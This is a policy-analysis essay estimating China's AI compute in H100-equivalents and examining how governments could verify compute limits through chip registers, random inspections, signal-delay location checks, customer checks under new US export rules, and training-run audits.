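The Chinese government publishes a total for what it calls intelligent computing, measured in EFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations per second). The National Data Administration's figure for the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). An industry ministry official announced the newest figure in October, 2,592 EFLOPS for the end of September 2026 (周 and 赵, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, 2026).

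None of these announcements gives the number format. A 16-bit speed converts to twice as many H100e as the same speed in 8-bit.

| Date | EFLOPS | H100e if 16-bit | H100e if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million | 1.1 million |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |

The 16-bit reading fits the chip counts better. In Zakaria's count, legal imports and Chinese-made chips alone come to 1.37 million H100e, so under the 8-bit reading the official total would leave out about 40% of that compute. Adding smuggled chips brings the count to 1.8 million, fairly close to the 1.6 million under the 16-bit reading. This is only indirect evidence, since the official total might exclude chips not yet installed. The conversion also assumes that every chip is twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, and some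 are not.

The official series has an odd jump at the end of 2025. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that the June figure was up 177% on a year earlier, which implies 789 EFLOPS in June 2025. The September figure was up 146%, which implies 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. Capacity would then have grown by 536 EFLOPS in the last three months of 2025, or about 540,000 H100e on the 16-bit reading. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of all the AI compute Huawei sold that year. Companies may have switched on a backlog of chips, or the agencies may not count the same facilities, since the figure for the end of 2025 comes from a different agency than the others.

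Other official numbers measure something other than China's total compute. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a goal of more than 300 exaflops by 2025 for a national network that pools computing power. Anyone who mistook this for the total would underestimate it by a factor of five.

Growth rates are more useful than levels here because they don't depend on the number format, as long as the format stays the same. The official total rose by 63% in the first nine months of 2026, a pace of about 1.9-fold a year. Corvino's three scenarios for the end of 2026 were fleets of 5, 11 and 22 million H100e. Reaching those sizes from 2.8 million would require growth of 1.8-fold, 4-fold and 8-fold, so the official series supports only the lowest scenario.

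The government also counts facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips. There were 52 in June, and *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90% of total computing capacity* (2026) gives the same number for September. Satellite analysts could study that few sites one by one, as they have done at Horinger. But the count only shows that these sites hold at least 520,000 chips in total, while Zakaria's figures imply that China had nearly five million. Many of the remaining chips could be in smaller buildings that are harder to find.

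### Located, owned or used

A national total depends on whether it counts chips by location, owner or user. The chips ByteDance uses in Malaysia count toward Malaysia by location and toward China by use. Epoch AI's ownership data assigns rented chips to the cloud company, in this case Aolani. These chips amount to 90,000 H100e, slightly more than the estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger.

Zakaria's figures can produce three different totals for China:

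| What is counted | H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.4 million |
| Those plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million |
| Those plus remote access abroad | 2.8 million |

Published estimates of China's share of the world total differ for the same reason. Epoch AI notes that its ownership estimate of just over 5% leaves out smuggled chips. Its customs-based estimate of about 10% covers chips that ended up in China. ChinaTalk's total works out at about 14%, because it includes chips in other countries. Most of the almost threefold gap between the first figure and the last comes from what the analysts chose to count, rather than from disagreement between them.

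The categories also overlap. Chinese companies built some of the foreign clusters in Zakaria's remote-access figure, so those chips may have Chinese owners as well as Chinese users. Chips in China do some work for people elsewhere, such as DeepSeek's many foreign users, whom Corvino included in Chinese demand.

Totals based on access can't be added up across countries. As Zakaria points out, American customers could presumably rent some of the same foreign chips, so a count of what each country can reach would include those chips twice. A count of actual use would avoid this, but it could change quickly even if no chips moved. If ByteDance gave up its Malaysian chips and an American company rented them the next day, 90,000 H100e would move from China's total to America's.

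## What would monitoring require beyond estimates?

A government that wanted to enforce a limit on AI compute would need to know how many chips exist, where they are and who uses them, and what they are computing. Each is harder to find out than the one before and requires more cooperation. For example, customs records and satellite images don't show when a rented chip gets a new user.

| What an inspector needs to know | Evidence from outside | Whose cooperation it takes |
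|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | Revenue, packaging capacity, memory sales | Chip designers and factories |
| Where they are and who uses them | Customs records, satellite images, reported rentals | Owners and cloud companies |
| What they compute | Power use, released models | Owners and the people who run the work |

Outside estimates of AI compute are too imprecise for monitoring, because an error of even 1% could hide a large training run. If 1% of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 ran for 90 days at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than xAI needed to train Grok 4.

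### A register of chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes how a government could check that nobody had secretly trained a forbidden model. The plan depends on knowing who owns every data-centre AI chip, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock. (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model.)

When a factory finishes a chip, the designer could enter its serial number and first buyer in a register. Each later owner would report selling, moving or scrapping the chip. Inspectors would compare the number of entries with the factory's records, which give an exact count, while outsiders can only estimate an upper limit. The register would also include chips that designers keep for themselves, such as Google's TPUs.

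Shavit considers the system feasible because advanced chips come from a few places and inspectors can track them from there. Chinese production is the obvious gap, because only Huawei, its factories and the Chinese government could supply serial numbers for the Ascend chips made in China.

Chips already sold would also be hard to monitor. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had bought hundreds of thousands of chips, that many lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them. The stock is now far larger. If it keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold before a register began would make up about 15% of the total after two years and 6% after three. But until those chips wore out, their owners could still use them for a very large training run.

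### How many chips must an inspector check?

A register is only as good as the checks on it. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips and has secretly sold 1,000 of them. An inspector picks *n* serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each has a 99% chance of being in place, so the chance that all of them are there is about 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, the inspector needs that number to be 5% or less:

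n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298

So the inspector has to check about 300 chips, or 0.3% of the total. Smaller thefts take much more work to detect.

| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 298 |
| 100 | About 2,950 |
| 10 | About 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the register if the share of missing chips stays the same. With 1% missing from ten million chips, 299 checks would be enough.

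This partly answers the objection that an owner could scatter chips across many small sites. Small sites are hard to find in satellite images, but the inspector draws serial numbers from a list, so the sample is the same size however many sites hold the chips. Scattering them still raises travel costs. Shavit suggests that owners could instead send the selected chips to a neutral inspection site, after removing storage and other sensitive parts. Companies that don't want foreign inspectors in their data centres might also prefer this.

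The calculation assumes that the owner cannot predict which chips the inspector will check or return missing chips before the inspection. The inspector must also be able to tell a real chip from a fake with a copied serial number.

Even then, one missing chip doesn't prove much. If an inspector checks 300 chips and cannot find one of them, the missing share could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%. Owners also lose paperwork and throw away broken parts. If 0.5% of register entries were wrong for innocent reasons, 300 checks would turn up one or two discrepancies on average, and the inspector would have to investigate each. Inspectors also cannot find unregistered chips by sampling the register.

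### Checking location by signal delay

Inspecting chips in person is slow, so several proposals would have the chips send reports remotely. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the options and favours a system based on "pings", supplemented by physical inspections.

A server at a known place sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back. The server checks the signature, which only that chip could have made, and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

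Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in an optical fibre, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Hainan, the closest large Chinese territory to Kuala Lumpur, is about 1,900 kilometres away, so a round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip there would take at least 19 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed up the signal, so a chip in China could not appear to be in Malaysia.

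That makes the test much stronger than the internet addresses used for Cambridge's mining map, which Chinese miners could disguise with a foreign proxy. A proxy in Kuala Lumpur would have to forward the random number to the chip in China and wait for its signature, and the extra delay would reveal the proxy.

Cables don't run in straight lines, and network equipment adds delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. Some data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor are closer to Singapore than that, so a ping could not always show which country a chip was in. It could easily rule out China, which matters more for American export controls.

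The method has two larger weaknesses. A chip that doesn't respond might have been smuggled, but it might also be broken, switched off, or in a secure building with no internet connection. And someone who extracted a chip's secret key could respond from anywhere. Shavit notes that security experts generally expect a determined attacker with unlimited physical access to defeat a chip's protections. Most such attacks visibly damage the chip, which is one reason inspectors would still need to see some chips.

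CSET concludes that the cost of location checks would be "feasible but non-trivial". The checks would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET thinks their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends that one body keep track of where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and that an independent company run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

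The chip industry has given different answers about whether chips can be tracked. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

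On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses signal delay and server data to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

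That is a large trial, but 100,000 is only about 0.5% of the AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. The trial is also better evidence of how the check works with cooperative customers than with smugglers, who can leave the software off. The check can catch smugglers only if someone notices which chips are not reporting.

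### Checking who rents the chips

A ping cannot show who is using a chip, but the cloud company that rents it out can find out.

Customer checks would resemble those banks carry out. Before renting out a large number of chips, a provider would verify the customer's identity, find out who ultimately owns the customer, and add up everything the customer rents under different accounts. Above a set amount, the provider would have to report the customer, obtain a licence or refuse. The provider wouldn't need to look at the customer's data, since it already records chip-hours for billing.

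A new American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, makes such checks necessary for many providers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on access to American technology. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

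"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which the export rules define as a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations. An H100's TPP is about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia have a combined TPP nearly 120 times the threshold.

The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips. Centres already serving them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the customer is a qualifying company with an American headquarters or parent. Sellers must report exempt sales, which could give the Commerce Department part of a register for the five countries.

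Data centres that share work as a single system count together. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of 50 unconnected data centres and have 35,000 in total without crossing the threshold at any of them, as long as no other covered customers used those sites. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Using a finished model to answer users' questions would be much easier, since each site could run its own copy.

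The rule depends on what the seller knows, so a front company with a clean ownership record could get around it. It also exempts commercial recommenders, which choose the posts or products people see. A provider can check a company's headquarters in public records, but it would need to know what the chips are computing to tell whether they are running a recommender or training a language model.

### New laws in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

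Congress is close to requiring location checks. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so they have a good chance of becoming law, but they had not done so as of 4 December.

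One of them, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be a ping system, an inspection programme or something else. It mentions "periodic" audits, but Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice because owners could otherwise move the evidence before inspectors arrive. The sampling calculation supports that objection. 300 random checks would easily catch a thousand missing chips, but an owner who knows the date might borrow chips back for the day.

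The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access to chips. The November rule covers remote access indirectly, through the sale and transfer of the hardware. The three bills joining the defence package include the AI Overwatch Act but not the Remote Access Security Act. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act also contains language on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months as well.

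The European Union requires reporting on models rather than chips. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Developers must also document how much computation they used. Data centres in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report their energy use every year, but those reports don't list AI's energy use separately.

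China requires companies to register recommendation algorithms and public generative AI services with its internet regulator. These registers cover software, so they would not help an inspector count chips. China publishes its official total for intelligent computing without the facility-level records an outsider would need to check it.

The EU and China mostly rely on what companies declare. A developer that has used 2 × 10²⁵ operations could report 8 × 10²⁴, and examining the finished model would not prove the report false.

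### Checking a training run

Shavit's proposal tries to make such a lie detectable. It works in four steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the model that is in the chip's memory. It stores a hash of the copy where the owner cannot change it, and the owner keeps the copy itself.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and saved versions of the model along the way.
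3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner must produce the transcript of the run it came from. Inspectors check that this training really would have produced those parameters, and that the run was allowed.

Nobody can find a different set of parameters that gives the stored hash, so the owner has to produce the real ones. Those parameters result from a particular sequence of data and settings, and Shavit thinks it is plausible, though not proven, that nobody could invent a false training history that leads to them.

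Repeating a whole training run would cost too much, but inspectors could repeat random pieces. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the owner has faked 100 of them. Checking 29 random segments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, using about 3% of the original run's compute. But if the owner had faked only one segment, to hide some forbidden data, the inspectors would probably miss it. Results can also differ slightly between runs, because the chips may add numbers in a different order, so inspectors would have to allow small differences without letting a forgery pass.

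Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would need to check. The main example assumes ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100 and each taking a snapshot every ten days on average. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that takes 232 people, slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had in 2021.

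The table applies Shavit's formula to a world with 20 million H100s.

| Limit on a training run (operations) | Chips to check per year |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (the EU's threshold) | 153,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 15,300 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (about the size of Grok 4) | 3,000 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. The 90% chance applies to runs that reach at least twice the limit, since a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit would not show a violation. Shavit's formula also assumes that the cheater runs every chip at its full rated speed. Real training is less efficient, so it takes more chips or more time, which makes it easier to catch.

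All this assumes that the chips have the necessary software and security features. Shavit presented the scheme as an outline with open problems. Location checks are the only proposal here that a chipmaker has begun to require of its customers.

### Trade secrets

A training transcript contains almost everything an AI company wants to hide from its competitors. In Shavit's scheme, the owner gives the inspectors hashes of the transcripts, and the two sides run the checks together on secure equipment. Cryptographic methods can also prove that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, but in 2023 Shavit judged them far too slow for large training runs.

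Another approach is to use the hardware itself to do the checking. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes receipts that describe a chip's work without revealing the details. A receipt might confirm that a company had not trained a model above a certain size.

Receipts could also help with monitoring chips used for work other than AI. AI chips can run climate simulations, and Shavit had no simple way to distinguish these from training, so some chips would have had to be exempt from monitoring. With receipts, a laboratory could add up a month of simulation records to show that a set of chips had done no AI work.

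Inspectors would then have to trust the chips that issue the receipts. Shavit notes that a chipmaker and an owner could work together to build in a way to switch off the records. That would be a serious worry if the inspectors came from one country and the chipmaker from a rival.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses a tighter form of control, in which chips regularly send out certificates of their work and lose some of their functions if they receive no confirmation. That would make it hard to hide a chip by disconnecting it. It would also give whoever sends the confirmations a kill switch, which Monero's developers feared a concentrated ASIC industry would create. A hospital or a foreign government might reasonably refuse to depend on chips that another country could disable.

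### Accounting for every chip-hour

The closest AI equivalent of a hashrate would come from adding these records together, which researchers call compute accounting. Inspectors start with the number of chips and how long they ran, then subtract all the work that the owner has declared and the inspectors have checked. If too little is left over for a forbidden training run, they can rule one out.

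For example, 20,000 H100s running for 30 days provide 14.4 million chip-hours. If the owner can account for 95% of them, 720,000 are unaccounted for. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, that is about 10²⁴ operations, so the owner would need the same gap every month for ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A 5% gap worldwide would be much more worrying, since 5% of 20 million H100s is a million chips.

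Mining and compute accounting both rely on evidence that a machine has done a particular piece of work. For hashrate, the evidence only has to establish that miners did at least a certain amount. A miner who hides machines makes the hashrate too low and earns nothing from them. Enforcing a limit on AI compute requires evidence that a company did no more than a certain amount, and inspectors can only show this if they know about every chip. Unlike Bitcoin, compute accounting therefore depends on the register.

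Checking a training run also takes far more computation than checking a Bitcoin block. Repeating 3% of a run the size of Grok 4 would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the EU's threshold for a whole model. The company would also have to share its records with the checker.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of compute accounting as medium and identifies a way to evade it. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that would take 10²⁵ operations without repetition may take 1.5 × 10²⁵ with it. An owner could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use a third of the chips' time for something else.

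Repeating the work and timing it would catch a crude version of this trick, but the owner could hand over slower code than it had used. The random snapshots offer some protection, because a chip that spent a third of its time on a secret run would eventually record some of that run's parameters, and the owner would have no acceptable transcript for them.

Owners could also disguise the work itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that inspectors can't assume that the data entering a cluster is the training data, or that the file coming out is the model. The real training data or model could be hidden inside something that looks harmless.

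### Would a compute limit keep working?

Critics of compute limits argue that better methods will let companies build the same models with fewer chips. If a government banned models above a certain level of ability by setting the limit at 10²⁶ operations, and better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year, the limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years to keep enforcing the ban. If the world's computing capacity also kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the number of checks required under Shavit's formula would rise from 15,300 a year to about 7.2 million, which would take 7,200 inspectors.

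A limit on only the largest runs would be much easier to sustain. If the limit grew at the same rate as the world's capacity, the number of checks would stay at 15,300. Shavit accepts that the scheme would miss smaller models, but expects the models of greatest concern to be near the frontier, where training takes the most chips. Whether compute monitoring is worth building depends heavily on whether that expectation is correct. Monitoring could give society time to prepare for each new level of ability, but it could not keep that ability out of reach for long. People can also copy a finished model without leaving a trace and run it on ordinary gaming chips.

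Shavit rules out extending the system to personal computers, because that would mean policing what private citizens do with their own machines. Monitoring only data-centre chips protects most people's privacy. But as AI methods improve, a government would be under pressure to include smaller and smaller machines to keep its limit working.

Supporters reply that without monitoring, governments often resort to cruder restrictions. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and a government that cannot tell which they are training may ban sales altogether. Shavit suggests that if the United States could check how Chinese companies used their chips, the two countries might agree on permitted uses and lift some of the export controls. Nuclear inspections work on a similar principle, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs.

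Rivals have also accepted inspections when both sides benefited. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors make random checks of its missiles in return for the right to check American ones. The current chip laws offer China no similar exchange. Beijing denounced the plan to put the three bills into the defence package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and it would have little reason to give American officials a list of Huawei's serial numbers.

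Within an agreement, refusing an inspection would look like evidence of guilt, as it does in a financial audit. A country that never signed would break no promise by refusing, and other governments would have to rely on intelligence and outside estimates. The Federation of American Scientists suggests satellite images as one layer of checks on future AI agreements. These images can reveal a large new data centre whether or not its owner cooperates. At Horinger, they helped analysts narrow Huawei's capacity to between 36,000 and 141,000 H100e. If China agreed to a limit of 100,000 H100e for that site, analysts could not tell from the images whether Huawei was complying.
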